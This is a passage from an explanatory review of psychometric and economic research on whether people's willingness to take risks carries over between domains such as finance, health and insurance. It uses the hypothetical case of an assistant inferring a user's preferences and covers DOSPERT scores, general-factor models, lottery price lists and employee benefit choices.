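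The average scores were 16.9 for ethics, 19.6 for finance, 20.6 for health and safety, 22.4 for recreation and 32.6 for social risks. The overall average is 22.4, so the shared differences contribute about

(5.5² + 2.8² + 1.8² + 0² + 10.2²) ÷ 4 ≈ 36

which is half of the 72.80. Without them, about 37 remains. The variance between persons also has to be recalculated, because the model estimates it by taking the variance of people's averages, about 25.3, and subtracting a fifth of the variance within persons. With the smaller figure it rises from 10.78 to about 18.

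The ratio is then roughly two to one, which corresponds to an average correlation between domains of 18 ÷ (18 + 37), or about 0.33. At that correlation, a person at the 90th percentile in one domain would be expected to be at about the 66th in another. Measurement error makes up part of the remaining 37. Blais and Weber judged its effect small after simulating added error with a variance of at most 1, but the alphas of their five subscales imply an average error variance of about 13.

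The 2002 paper has more direct evidence on whether people keep their rank across domains. Weber and colleagues called a student risk seeking in a domain if her score was more than one standard deviation above that domain's average, and risk averse if it was more than one below. This removes differences between domains that everyone shares. They stressed that none of the 116 students was averse in all five domains and that only four were seeking in all five. But only two were seeking in one domain and averse in another, compared with about 33 expected if standing in one domain were unrelated to standing in the others. The researchers had chosen the students to cover the whole range of total scores, which makes people look more consistent than a random sample would. Even so, students were much more often bold in one domain and average in another, or average in one and cautious in another, than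 at opposite extremes. Someone who invests very boldly but is unusually timid about her health may be rarer than the usual examples suggest.

### Tests against groups and behaviour

Weber and colleagues also asked the returning students how often they had recently done risky things. Scores correlated with reported behaviour in the same domain at 0.71 for health, 0.74 for ethics and 0.64 for recreation. The correlation for social risks was only 0.21, but the four social behaviours on the list hardly correlated with each other.

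Financial scores correlated 0.37 with past financial risks and 0.43 with past health risks. The comparison is rough because the questionnaire listed only three financial behaviours, but it gives no evidence that financial scores were specifically related to financial behaviour. Results were similar in a paid card game, where students chose five times between a pile of cards with a fixed payoff and a pile that might pay more or nothing. The number of risky choices correlated 0.28 with financial scores, 0.24 with ethics scores and 0.22 with health scores.

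*Domain Specificity in Experimental Measures and Participant Recruitment* (Hanoch, Johnson and Wilke, 2006) tested the scale on people already known for taking a particular risk, such as bungee jumpers. According to the summary in *HEXACO Personality Traits and Risky Choices in Hypothetical Financial Lotteries* (Wiszniewski and Liberska, 2026), extreme sports enthusiasts were more willing than others to take recreational risks but not especially prone to health or financial ones. Smokers took more health risks than non-smokers but did not differ from them in other domains.

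These results count against copying a rank from one domain to another. They are weaker evidence against a looser kind of transfer, because people chosen for being extreme in one respect will nearly always be less extreme in anything that correlates imperfectly with it. Blais and Weber describe the extreme groups as sometimes "quite risk averse" in other domains, but Hanoch and colleagues themselves use the word "moderate". The recreational half of the result is also partly circular, because bungee jumping is an item on the scale.

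Athletes seem to take more risk in at least one setting outside their sport. Keller, Bieleke and Wolff (2021), in *Bursting balloons*, had 1,313 people play the balloon-pumping game online. Climbers and snowboarders took more risk than students, online workers and competitive video-game players, even though the game involves no physical danger. The video-game players are the best comparison because they, like the athletes, played only for points. They were also younger and more often male than the athletes, which usually goes with taking more risk.

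Blais and Weber report a study outside the laboratory in which Mexican high-school students' health and recreation scores predicted their estimated blood alcohol levels. Weller, Ceschi and Randolph (2015), in *Decision-making competence predicts domain-specific risk attitudes*, cite one study in which ethics scores predicted real dishonesty in a laboratory, and another in which people with a more favourable attitude to gambling were more likely to trade shares excessively. The second result links gambling attitudes to investing behaviour, although the scale treats gambling and investing separately.

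In at least one study, domain-specific attitudes clearly failed to explain why the same person took different risks in different tasks. Deck, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *A failed attempt to explain within subject variation in risk taking behavior*, gave people several paid tasks that involved risk, and the same person often behaved quite differently from one task to the next. A delegate could know Dana's score in every domain and still be unable to predict which paid gambles she would accept.

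### Where does a domain end?

The health and safety items cover topics such as helmets, seat belts, sunscreen and heavy drinking. *DOSPERT+M* tested whether they also cover medical decisions by adding six medical activities and surveying 344 members of a nationally representative American panel. The activities were giving blood, donating a kidney to a stranger, joining a drug trial, taking daily allergy medication, having a knee replaced, and having general anaesthesia for a wisdom tooth.

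Scores on the six medical items correlated only 0.12 with health and safety scores, which was not statistically significant. They correlated 0.28 with recreation, 0.33 with finance and 0.41 with social risks. So Dana's financial score would have been a better guide to her medical score than her health and safety score would. The medical items had an alpha of only 0.49, far too low for practical use, and low reliability weakens every correlation. But it can't explain why the same six items correlated much more strongly with social scores than with health and safety scores.

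A more likely explanation is that the two groups of items concern different things. Most of the health and safety activities involve neglecting a precaution, while a careful person might choose a knee replacement for the sake of her health. Three of the medical activities mainly help other people, so a high score may partly reflect generosity. None of the six resembles the choice between Dana's two treatments, and the researchers did not check the scores against any real medical decision.

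The original scale's domains were also hard to separate. Weber and colleagues wrote an item about buying illegal drugs as an ethical risk, but moved it to the health domain because students treated it as a health risk. In their second sample, ethics and health scores correlated at 0.61, nearly twice as strongly as investing and gambling scores, even though the scale puts investing and gambling under the same heading. Shou and Olney mention a later study in which the correlation between ethics and health reached 0.71. If domains are groups of activities that people approach alike, the usual topics are a poor way to define them.

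The first version of the scale included an item about openly disagreeing with one's boss in front of co-workers, which is similar to Dana's complaint to her employer. Students' answers to it correlated about as strongly with their answers to the gambling items as with their answers to the social ones. The 40-item scale omits this item and instead includes one about asking for a raise.

This results from how people build questionnaires. Weber and colleagues first assigned each activity to a domain, then kept the activities whose responses agreed best with others in that domain. This is a sensible way to get consistent scores, but it also removes many activities that fall between domains, and a delegate will face a lot of those. Neither version of DOSPERT has an item about insurance, so the assistant would have to decide which score applies to Dana's deductible.

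### What ratings of imagined activities leave out

People may say they are unlikely to do an activity because they have little opportunity to do it, whatever their attitude to its risk. *Discriminating Formal Representations of Risk in Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, a brain-imaging study, relied on ratings of risk and benefit instead of likelihood. The researchers expected likelihood ratings to be insensitive because college students would be unlikely to bet on horses or buy speculative stock, however risky they thought it was. A 19-year-old's low score for financial risk taking may therefore be a poor guide to how she will invest at 40.

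Some items also depend on where a person lives. Shou and Olney note that filing a tax return is uncommon in many East Asian countries, so people there may find it hard to say whether they would take questionable deductions. They also cite evidence that the same score may reflect different levels of risk taking in men and women. A percentile compares a person with a group, so an assistant could place Dana quite differently if it compared her with American students rather than with people of her own age and country.

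People may also answer dishonestly. Students who were keen to make a good impression reported being less willing to take ethical risks (a correlation of −0.51) and health risks (−0.34). They may have understated their willingness, but Weber and colleagues also suggest that people who care about their image may really avoid such behaviour. A user who knows that a company will store her answers has more reason to make them look good than an anonymous student has. Whether an assistant should act on a user's willingness to harm others is a separate question.

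Careless answers are easier to detect. Weller and colleagues had 921 Italians complete a survey and removed 67 for giving every DOSPERT activity the same rating. In the medical study, 11 people rated giving blood as riskier than donating a kidney. Researchers can drop such people and still have a sample, but an assistant has only one user and would need to ask her again.

Even a careful and honest rating is very different from a decision. The item about speculative stock specifies 5% of a year's income but gives no odds of losing it, so two people who both answer "extremely likely" may be picturing different gambles.

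## Studies that compare many measures: is there a general willingness to take risks?

People often call someone a risk taker without saying which risks they mean. If such descriptions are accurate, Dana's answers about investing partly reflect a willingness that also affects which treatments she chooses and how she words letters. To find out, researchers have given the same people many different measures, or pooled surveys that contain hundreds of them, and looked for a general factor, which is a statistical summary of what a person's risk measures across domains have in common. Several studies have found one, but it is weaker than the usual headline figures suggest, and it barely predicts how people choose between gambles.

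### Asking people about risk in general

The simplest way to measure people's willingness to take risks is to ask them. In the 2004 German Socio-Economic Panel survey, 22,019 adults rated how willing they were to take risks in general, on a scale from 0 to 10. They used the same scale to rate their willingness to take risks in driving, money, sport and leisure, career, and health. Clatterbuck and colleagues' proposed assistant would start from a similar general rating.

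Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2009), in *Individual risk attitudes*, found the answers "strongly but not perfectly correlated across contexts". Correlations don't have to be very high for several questions to look like measures of one trait. If every pair of the six questions correlated at 0.5, the best single weighted sum of them would capture

(1 + 5 × 0.5) ÷ 6 ≈ 58%

of the variation in all six. Yet a person's answer about money would account for only 25% (0.5²) of the variation in answers about health.

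Dohmen and colleagues also checked the general question against behaviour. They visited another 450 adults at home and offered them paid lotteries, and those who had called themselves more willing to take risks made riskier choices. In the main survey, the general question predicted whether people held shares, worked for themselves, played sports or smoked. However, the question about the matching domain was the best predictor of each behaviour, such as the health question for smoking. A 2005 version of the paper reported that the general question predicted all the behaviours examined, while a standard lottery question predicted only some of them.

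This suggests that an assistant that can ask only one question should ask about risk in general, but that an assistant choosing Dana's treatment should ask about health. However, the matching question may predict well partly because it is circular. When a smoker rates her willingness to take health risks, she can think of her cigarettes, so her answer partly describes the behaviour that researchers then predict from it. Dana has never faced this choice of treatments, so she has no such memory.

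### How a bifactor model splits a score

Researchers who want to separate general from domain-specific willingness often use a bifactor model. It divides the differences between people on each measure into a part that all the measures share, a part that only measures in the same group share, and a remainder:

score = g × general factor + d × domain factor + remainder

The numbers g and d are loadings, which indicate how strongly the measure reflects each factor. If the scores and factors all have a variance of 1, and the factors are uncorrelated, the general factor accounts for g² of the measure's variance and the domain factor for d².

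Suppose an investing questionnaire has g = 0.5 and d = 0.6, and a health questionnaire has g = 0.6 and d = 0.4.

| | General | Domain | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investing questionnaire | 25% | 36% | 39% |
| Health questionnaire | 36% | 16% | 48% |

Only the general factor connects the two questionnaires, so the model predicts that they correlate at 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. Two investing questionnaires with the same loadings would also share the domain factor and correlate at 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61. In practice, researchers start with the measured correlations and use a computer to find the loadings that reproduce them most closely. If even the best loadings reproduce them badly, the model does not fit.

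The remainder contains random error, such as misread questions, and anything lasting that only this measure picks up, such as a fondness for one kind of game.

Any set of measures that all correlate positively will produce a general factor, so the factor does not have to correspond to a single thing in the mind. Intelligence researchers have worked with a general factor for over a century and still dispute why people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others.

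### Thirty-nine measures of the same people

The most thorough attempt to find a general factor of risk taking is *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, by Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017). They had 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 spend a day in a laboratory in Basel or Berlin and complete 39 measures. Of these, 22 were propensity measures, including DOSPERT, the German survey questions, and scales of impulsivity and thrill-seeking. Eight were frequency measures of activities such as drinking, smoking and gambling. The other nine came from tasks such as lotteries and the balloon game, in which participants could at most double or lose a bonus of 15 Swiss francs or 10 euros.

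Propensity measures correlated with one another at 0.20 on average, frequency measures at 0.18, and behavioural measures at only 0.08. The average correlation between a propensity measure and a behavioural one was 0.06. Frey and colleagues also ranked everyone from 1 to 1,507 on each measure and averaged each person's ranks. For the behavioural measures, these averages looked almost as if the ranks had been random. A person who kept pumping the balloon was hardly more likely than anyone else to pick risky lotteries.

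Frey and colleagues nevertheless extracted a general factor. It explained a substantial part of the variation in many propensity and frequency measures, but almost none in the behavioural ones. They also found seven narrower factors, for health, finance, recreation, traffic, work, impulsivity and choices between lotteries. When 109 participants repeated the measures six months later, their scores on the general factor correlated 0.85 with their earlier scores. The average correlation was 0.68 for single propensity measures and 0.46 for single behavioural ones.

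Combining many measures cancels out some of their random error, which accounts for part of the 0.85. But a factor combining the lottery tasks was hardly more stable than the tasks themselves, so the general factor probably summarises something lasting about people.

An assistant can't put its user through a day of laboratory tests, but Frey and colleagues also looked at how well shorter measures could stand in for the general factor. The single general question correlated 0.57 with it, and DOSPERT's health items correlated 0.79. Asking Dana about seat belts and heavy drinking might therefore reveal more about her general willingness to take risks than asking her about it directly.

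### What "61% of the explained variance" means

Frey and colleagues report that the general factor accounted for 61% of the explained variance. This does not mean that it accounts for 61% of the differences in how people behave. The whole model explained only 31% of the variance in the 39 measures, so the general factor's share of the total was

0.61 × 0.31 ≈ 19%

The seven narrower factors explained another 12%, and 69% remained unexplained. The general factor's 19% is an average over scores on very different measures, most of them ratings. The share also depends on which measures researchers include. When Frey and colleagues kept only the 13 most closely related measures, none of them behavioural, the general factor explained about 27% of the total, half of the 53% that all the factors explained together.

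In a 2018 overview of risk preference, Mata, Frey and colleagues compare the general factor of risk taking, which captures "over 50 percent of the systematic variance" in risk measures, with a general factor that they say captures about 50% of the variance in psychiatric symptoms. The first percentage excludes the variance that the model failed to explain, so the comparison makes the two factors seem much closer than they are.

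Still, 19% means that a typical measure correlates with the general factor at about 0.44 (√0.19), which is respectable in psychology. But Dana's assistant doesn't know her general willingness to take risks. It has to infer this from her investing score and then infer her attitude to health risks from that. Each inference relies on a correlation of about 0.44, so two typical measures from different domains would correlate at only 0.44 × 0.44, or about 0.19.

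### A general factor or correlated domains?

DOSPERT's items were meant to separate domains, so a general factor should be hard to find in them. In *Structure of the Dospert*, Highhouse, Nye and colleagues (2016) fitted a bifactor model to 921 people's answers and found evidence of a general disposition as well as the separate domains.

In *Towards a Typology of Risk Preference*, Frey, Duncan and Weber (2020) compared six models of the answers that 3,123 American adults gave to the 30-item version. The table shows five of them. The fit index is close to 1 when a model reproduces the correlations between items well, and researchers often want at least 0.90.

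| Model | Variance explained | Fit index |
|---|---|---|
| General factor only | 19% | 0.43 |
| Five original domains, free to correlate | 38% | 0.80 |
| Six revised domains, free to correlate | 41% | 0.90 |
| Five original domains plus a general factor | 43% | 0.86 |
| Six revised domains plus a general factor | 44% | 0.89 |

The result in the first row rules out the idea that people differ only in their overall willingness to take risks. Frey, Duncan and Weber preferred the model in the last row, in which the general factor accounts for 38% of the explained variance, or about 17% of the total. Item loadings on that factor ranged from −0.06 to 0.60, so some items hardly reflected it.

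However, the six revised domains fit about as well without a general factor, although leaving out four of the 30 items gives that model an advantage. Its correlations between domains average 0.34 but range from 0.04 to 0.68, so the average is a poor guide to any one pair. The choice between the two models matters for theories of personality but much less for a delegate, which needs the correlation between particular domains.

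A smaller study appears to support a general factor more strongly. In *Beyond money*, Reeck, Mullette-Gillman and colleagues (2022) gave the 40-item version to 304 people in North Carolina. They used a second-order model, in which the general factor affects the answers only through the domains. Adding the general factor raised the fit index from 0.56 to 0.87, which was still poor. The index reached 0.92 only after they used the data to decide on further changes to the model.

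The jump from 0.56 is weaker evidence for a general factor than it seems, because the model without one did not let the domains correlate at all. We can tell this from the published degrees of freedom. Forty items have 780 correlations between them (40 × 39 ÷ 2), and estimating one loading per item leaves 740 degrees of freedom, the number that Reeck and colleagues report. Letting the six domains correlate would have used another 15. Their comparison therefore shows that the domains are related, as the correlations in Weber and colleagues' original samples had already shown, but not that a general factor is the best explanation of the relation.

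Reeck and colleagues also tested the factors against paid choices. Each participant chose 120 times between a sure sum and a gamble, such as $5 or a 50% chance of $16. The researchers used these choices to calculate each participant's risk premium, the extra expected value that person needed before the gamble seemed as good as the sure sum. Participants who scored a standard deviation higher on the general factor had premiums about 0.17 standard deviations lower. The figure for the investing factor was 0.12, and dropping that factor from the model made no significant difference.

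Reeck and colleagues suggest that financial advisers should therefore also ask about familiar domains such as health and recreation. This would reverse the direction of transfer in Dana's case, using her attitude to other risks to guide her investments. But both effects are small and similar in size. The investing factor was also at a disadvantage because it came from only four items, two of which describe fairly safe investments.

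### Bold investors who are careful about their health

Frey, Duncan and Weber also looked for groups of people with similar combinations of scores. About two thirds of their sample fitted one of four profiles:

- "Cautious" people (21%) took fewer risks than average except in social and ethical matters, where they were about average.
- "Recreational adventurers" (18%) were cautious in general but bold in recreation.
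- "Financial gamblers" (15%) were bold in investing and gambling, careful about health, and about average otherwise.
- "Daredevils" (13%) were bold in most domains, though average in investing and cautious in social matters.

So the bold investor who takes care of her health is a fairly common type, even if few people are at opposite extremes in the two domains. The domain scores in these profiles exclude what the general factor covers. A daredevil with an average score on the investing factor may still answer investing questions boldly because she is bold in general. If Dana answers those questions boldly, her assistant might not be able to tell from her answers alone whether she is a financial gambler who is careful about her health or a daredevil who isn't. A few questions about her health could help it distinguish the two.

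Frey, Duncan and Weber suggest predicting people's risk profiles from demographic data when a detailed assessment isn't feasible. In their sample, being male multiplied the odds of having a daredevil rather than a cautious profile by nearly six. An assistant that can ask its user about her attitudes to risk has little justification for guessing them from her sex.

### Why noisy measures can't agree closely

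The average correlation of 0.17 that Bagaïni and colleagues found between risk measures is the strongest evidence against relying on a general willingness to take risks. It comes from 28 long-running survey projects, and their whole database covers 579,114 respondents. But a low correlation can also result from poor measurement. Even if two measures capture exactly the same trait, random error in each will keep them from agreeing perfectly. The highest correlation they can be expected to reach is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For a propensity measure with a reliability of 0.61 and a behavioural measure with a reliability of 0.25, this cap is

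√(0.61 × 0.25) ≈ 0.39

Dividing an observed correlation by its cap gives a rough estimate of how closely the measures would agree without random error. The table shows these estimates, calculated from Bagaïni and colleagues' averages.

| Pair of measures | Average correlation | Cap | Correlation ÷ cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two propensity measures | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Two frequency measures | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
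| Two behavioural measures | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| One propensity, one behavioural | 0.1 or less | 0.39 | 0.26 or less |

Correcting for unreliability makes the behavioural measures look surprisingly consistent, but plausible estimates of their reliability range from 0.17 to 0.34. The corrected figure could therefore be between 0.59 and 1.18, and values above 1 are impossible. Frey and colleagues cite a recommendation to correct only measures with reliabilities of at least 0.7. Most of the behavioural measures also concern money, so even close agreement among them would not reveal much about other domains.

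The low figure in the last row is more trustworthy because Frey and colleagues' data also give a low figure. If their six-month correlations of 0.68 and 0.46 are treated as reliabilities, the highest correlation they could observe is about 0.56, and correcting for unreliability raises their observed correlation from 0.06 to only 0.11. Random error therefore can't explain most of the gap between what people say about their willingness to take risks and what they do in tasks.

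Bagaïni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by examining which pairs of measures agree best. Differences in reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in correlations. Whether the two measures concerned the same domain accounted for 11.2%, and whether they were of the same kind accounted for 7.5%. Unreliability still limits every correlation to some extent, but it is not the main reason why some pairs agree and others don't.

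Ratings may agree with one another partly because people draw on the same memories or the same flattering self-image. Frey and colleagues doubt that bias alone explains the agreement. They point to research on impulsivity, in which other people's descriptions of a person correlated at about 0.5 with the person's own ratings and only about 0.1 with tasks. Performance on tasks also depends on things other than a willingness to take risks, such as skill with numbers or learning from experience. For *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking* (2020), Tisdall, Frey and colleagues scanned the brains of 116 of the Berlin participants during the balloon game and a series of gambles. Whether brain activity was associated with more or less risk taking depended on the measure, so scans don't easily resolve the disagreement between measures.

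An assistant has to predict what Dana would really prefer, whereas a researcher predicts her score on another imperfect test. The only measurement error that limits the assistant is therefore the error in her stored profile. If her attitude were identical in both domains and the profile had a reliability of 0.61, the profile would correlate with that attitude at √0.61, or about 0.78. Studies that use a noisy lottery task as the outcome therefore understate how well a profile could predict real preferences.

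### How long an answer stays useful

A measure with a perfect reliability could still go out of date if people change. Bagaïni and colleagues separate the two problems with a formula for the correlation between answers t years apart:

correlation = reliability × [1 − c × (1 − s^t)]

Here c is the share of the reliable differences between people that can change, and s is how much of that changing part carries over from one year to the next. If c were 0.5 and s were 0.8 (invented values), a propensity measure with a reliability of 0.61 would correlate with itself at about 0.55 after one year and 0.40 after five, and the correlation would never fall below 0.305.

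Middle-aged people gave the most stable answers on propensity measures. If Dana is 20, her assistant should ask her again sooner than if she is 50. Stability also depends heavily on the type of measure. Reports of how often people did risky things had a reliability of 0.91 for smoking but only 0.18 for ethical risks. Behavioural measures had low reliability throughout, ranging from 0.33 for investment to 0.21 for insurance, the domain of Dana's deductible.

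Most of the propensity measures in this database consist of one question, which helps explain why they look so much less stable than Frey and colleagues' general factor. By a standard formula, averaging four equally good questions about the same thing raises a reliability of 0.61 to

(4 × 0.61) ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.61) ≈ 0.86

as long as their errors are independent. An assistant could thus make Dana's profile considerably more reliable by asking a few more questions, although this would do nothing to make her investing and health attitudes more alike.

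### How a weak general factor can still matter

The general factor does much better at predicting a person's total risk taking than any single choice. Suppose each of 20 decisions from different domains correlates at 0.44 with a person's general willingness, and they have nothing else in common. The correlation between her general willingness and the total number of risks she takes is then

(20 × 0.44) ÷ √(20 + 20 × 19 × 0.44²) ≈ 0.91

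Over many decisions, the influences specific to each one largely cancel out. Researchers can therefore reasonably treat willingness to take risks as a general trait when they want to know who will take many risks over a lifetime. A doctor who wants to know which treatment Dana prefers can reasonably ignore that trait. If a delegate used only her general score to make hundreds of decisions for her, it might roughly match her overall willingness to take risks and still choose wrongly in many of them.

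Homma and Takezawa (2024) call the combination of a general factor with behaviour that varies across settings "the paradox of risk preferences". In *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*, they simulated the evolution of agents that learn from good and bad surprises at different rates. Each agent kept the same two learning rates in every task, but learned to avoid or seek risk depending on which gave better results. A general trait can therefore produce different behaviour in different settings. The simulation offers one possible mechanism, but it has no domains like health or finance, and it was not designed to explain why some people take more risks than others.

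### What a general score adds to other information

In *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency*, Asp, Abed and Millroth (2026) found that a general score did not improve predictions of people's total risk-taking once they knew other things about a person, even though a total over many behaviours ought to favour a general measure. They asked 760 people, mostly recruited through Swedish social networks, 19 questions about behaviour, including how many cigarettes they had smoked in a day, how much they spent on gambling and how often they had recently complained to a boss or teacher. To calculate the total, they ranked people on each answer and added up the ranks.

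They then tried to predict the totals from 16 characteristics, including a scale of general willingness to take risks and separate questions about six domains. They fitted all 65,536 possible combinations of these predictors and gave more weight to those that the data supported better. The five clear predictors were impulsivity (with a standardised coefficient of 0.34), sensation seeking (0.20), attraction to health risks (0.19), attraction to social risks (0.11) and being male (0.09). Neither general willingness nor attraction to financial risks was a clear predictor.

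General willingness to take risks did predict the totals when Asp and colleagues used it alone, but it dropped out alongside the other characteristics because they already carried the same information. This contradicts Frey and colleagues less than it seems to, because they built their general factor partly from impulsivity and sensation-seeking scales. Asp and colleagues largely attribute to those two traits what Frey and colleagues count as general risk preference.

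The list of behaviours may also have favoured impulsivity, since it included missed deadlines and putting off work. Asp and colleagues reply that impulsivity also predicted health and economic risks when they analysed each group of behaviours separately. General willingness was not a likely predictor in any of these groups, but attraction to health risks predicted health behaviour. An assistant helping Dana choose a treatment would therefore do better to ask about health risks than to rely on a general score. But the study's closest item to that choice was how often people had avoided medical care they needed, which is very different from choosing between two treatments.

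## Observed choices: lotteries, insurance and retirement savings

Questionnaires record what people expect they would do. Economists often prefer to watch people choose, either between lotteries in a laboratory or between real insurance policies and investment funds. Unlike her questionnaire answers, Dana's brokerage record shows choices she made with her own money. But those choices depended on the options available, her beliefs about the odds, and whether she got round to choosing at all, as well as on her attitude to risk.

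### A price list for risk

In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) gave 212 people at three American universities a list of ten choices between two lotteries. The safe lottery pays $2.00 or $1.60, and the risky one pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize is the same for both lotteries and rises from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last.

| Chance of the higher prize | Average payoff, safe lottery | Average payoff, risky lottery |
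|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 |
| 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 |
| 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 |
| 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 |
| 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 |
| 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 |

Someone who cares only about the average payoff chooses the safe lottery in the first four rows and then switches to the risky one. The later a person switches, the more risk averse she is. A person with square-root utility makes six safe choices, because the safe lottery has the higher expected utility when the chance of the larger prize is 60% (1.35 against 1.30), but the risky one does when it is 70% (1.47 against 1.37).

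The experimenters picked one row at random and paid it out. They also multiplied all the prizes by 20, 50 or 90, sometimes hypothetically and sometimes for cash. With the largest prizes, the risky lottery paid $346.50 or $9. The table gives the average number of safe choices.

| Size of prizes | Hypothetical | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 5.2 |
| 20 times | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| 50 times | 5.1 | 6.8 |
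| 90 times | 5.3 | 7.2 |

People became much more cautious when the large prizes were real, but hardly changed when the prizes were imaginary. Six of the 18 people who faced the largest real prizes refused the risky lottery until it paid $346.50 for certain.

Harrison and co-authors objected that participants always made the high-stakes cash choices after the others, so the order might explain the difference. In a 2005 follow-up, also called *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury therefore had 168 students complete only one list each. Multiplying the prizes by 20 raised the average number of safe choices from 5.7 to 6.7 when the prizes were real, but only from 5.6 to 5.7 when they were hypothetical.

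An assistant that asks Dana what she would do with an imaginary $50,000 will therefore probably get an answer that is too bold. In the original experiment, higher stakes affected people differently. Of 150 people who faced real prizes at 20 times the original size, 84 became more cautious, 20 became less cautious and the rest did not change. Some of these differences must be noise, but correcting every user's answer by the same amount would still be wrong for many of them.

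### Why a different method gives a different rank

Holt and Laury chose their format partly because asking people to price lotteries gives contradictory results. People tend to ask a high price for a lottery ticket they own and offer a low price for one they don't. Suppose a ticket pays 20 euros or nothing on a coin toss, so it is worth 10 euros on average. If Dana would sell it for no less than 12 euros but pay at most 7 for it, she looks risk seeking as a seller and risk averse as a buyer.

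If everyone had the same gap between the two prices, people would keep their rank. But ranks can shift even between simple gambles over money. In the experiments in *Are Risk-Attitudes Related Across Domains and Response Modes?* (1990), people stated the sure sum, the probability or the prize that would make two options equally good. The gambles involved only gains, only losses, or both, and a person's rank for one type was generally only weakly related to their rank for another.

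Some of the reshuffling comes from error. In Holt and Laury's first round, 28 of the 212 participants switched to the risky lottery and then back again, although its odds had improved. According to *Eliciting risk preferences that predict risky health behavior*, lists of paired lotteries give noisier results for people who are less comfortable with numbers. The study used a simpler list, in which one option in each row is certain. This makes the arithmetic easier but may also change what the list measures. A person who particularly likes certainty could look more cautious on the simpler list than on Holt and Laury's, where both options are lotteries in every row but the last.

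Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Elicitation Methods*, measured the risk preferences of 4,282 Dutch people in several ways to estimate how much of the disagreement between methods is measurement error. Correcting for this error statistically raised the correlations between methods, so it explains part of the disagreement. This fits the low reliability of behavioural measures in Bagaïni and colleagues' pooled data.

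### Gambles over money and over health

For Dana's choice of treatment, the most relevant experiments give the same people gambles over money and over health. *Quantitative vs. Qualitative Outcomes* (2024) did this twice, nine months apart, and counted how often each participant took the risky option in each domain. The rank correlation between the two domains was 0.34 the first time and 0.33 the second. When participants did not know the exact odds, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.38.

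A correlation of 0.34 would put someone at the 90th percentile for money gambles at about the 67th for medical ones. The underlying attitudes may be more closely related than that, because neither measure was very stable. Choices made nine months apart correlated 0.61 for money and 0.46 for medicine. Taken as reliabilities, these figures imply that random error caps the correlation between the domains at about 0.53, and 0.34 is about 64% of that. The true share is probably lower, since some participants' attitudes may have changed over the nine months. Even so, this is better evidence for transfer from money to medicine than the correlation of 0.04 between the investing and health items in the first DOSPERT samples. The difference makes sense if people bring a similar attitude to gambles with a similar structure, because DOSPERT's health items, such as the one about seat belts, have little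 in common with its investing items.

Most other studies compare average levels of caution, which don't show whether the people who are more cautious than others in one domain are also more cautious in another. Galizzi, Miraldo and Stavropoulou, in *In sickness but not in wealth*, gave 300 outpatients at a university hospital in Athens matching price lists for money and health, with hypothetical outcomes. The patients were less risk averse about money than about health. In *Novel assessment of risk tolerance in acute healthcare settings* (2025), patients and staff in urgent-care services completed four sets of financial choices and two sets of health choices, and they too were more cautious about health. The most common pattern in both domains was to take the guaranteed option every time. People who do this get the same score however much their attitudes differ, so an assistant would need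 to offer them better gambles to tell them apart.

The average difference between attitudes to money risks and health risks also depends on the health outcome at stake. *Measuring multivariate risk preferences in the health domain* (Attema, L'Haridon and van de Kuilen, 2018) found similar risk preferences for wealth and length of life, although people were slightly closer to risk neutral about wealth. In *Is risk attitude outcome specific within the health domain* (2008), participants were risk averse when a gamble could kill them immediately but risk seeking about other health gambles. *Do Risk Attitudes Differ across Domains and Respondent Types?* (Prosser and Wittenberg, 2007) compared attitudes to health and money among patients and members of the public. *Measuring Aversion to Health Risks* cites this work as evidence that the two attitudes tend to differ, and concludes that researchers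 need to study patients' preferences about health directly. Dana's assistant would at least need to know whether "fail badly" includes dying during surgery.

Averages can also hide how much individuals' choices change over time. In *Decomposing social risk preferences for health and wealth* (2023), Attema and colleagues gave a large representative sample choices about risks that affect groups of people. On average, participants disliked risk and inequality when the outcomes were gains, whether in health or wealth. In *On the Stability of Social Risk Preferences for Health and Wealth* (2026), the same researchers found that individuals' earlier and later choices were only modestly correlated. A hospital setting a policy could rely on such averages more safely than an assistant choosing for one patient.

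Experiments cannot ethically change how long participants live, so researchers who study health gambles have to use imaginary outcomes. *An experimental investigation of social risk preferences for health* (2023) defends this practice because most of its results match earlier ones with real money. Its participants also answered repeated questions fairly consistently, so they were probably not answering at random, but they could still have consistently taken more risk than they would in real life. If imaginary health outcomes have the same effect as Holt and Laury's imaginary prizes, real patients will be more cautious than these experiments suggest.

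### Six choices by the same employees

The study of Alcoa employees by Einav and colleagues examines choices with real stakes. The 12,752 employees chose their 401(k) investments and their health, prescription drug, dental, short-term disability and long-term disability insurance. Alcoa had introduced new benefits for 2004, so most of the insurance choices were recent.

The rank correlation between people's choices was 0.59 for the two kinds of disability insurance and 0.40 for health and drug insurance. It was between 0.17 and 0.28 for the other pairs of insurance choices, and only 0.03 to 0.06 between the 401(k) choice and any insurance choice.

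The next table gives the share of the variation in each choice that different kinds of information could explain. The third column leaves out the most closely related choice, such as drug insurance when predicting health insurance. Demographics include age, sex, race, wage and years at the company.

| Choice to predict | All five other choices | Without the closest one | Demographics |
|---|---|---|---|
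| Health insurance | 22.7% | 8.2% | 3.7% |
| Drug insurance | 24.3% | 10.2% | 4.4% |
| Dental insurance | 10.2% | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| Short-term disability | 37.4% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Long-term disability | 36.8% | 5.4% | 3.3% |
| 401(k) investment | 0.4% | 0.4% | 4.3% |

An employee's other insurance choices predicted a given insurance choice at least four times as well as demographics did, but much of that predictive power came from the most closely related choice. Demographics predicted the employee's 401(k) choice about ten times as well as all five insurance choices together.

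This makes Dana's investments a poor basis for setting her deductible. If they are as weakly related to her health insurance choice as the employees' were, her 90th percentile for investing gives a predicted percentile of about the 53rd for health insurance. If the prediction were based instead on a 90th-percentile choice of drug insurance, it would be about the 70th.

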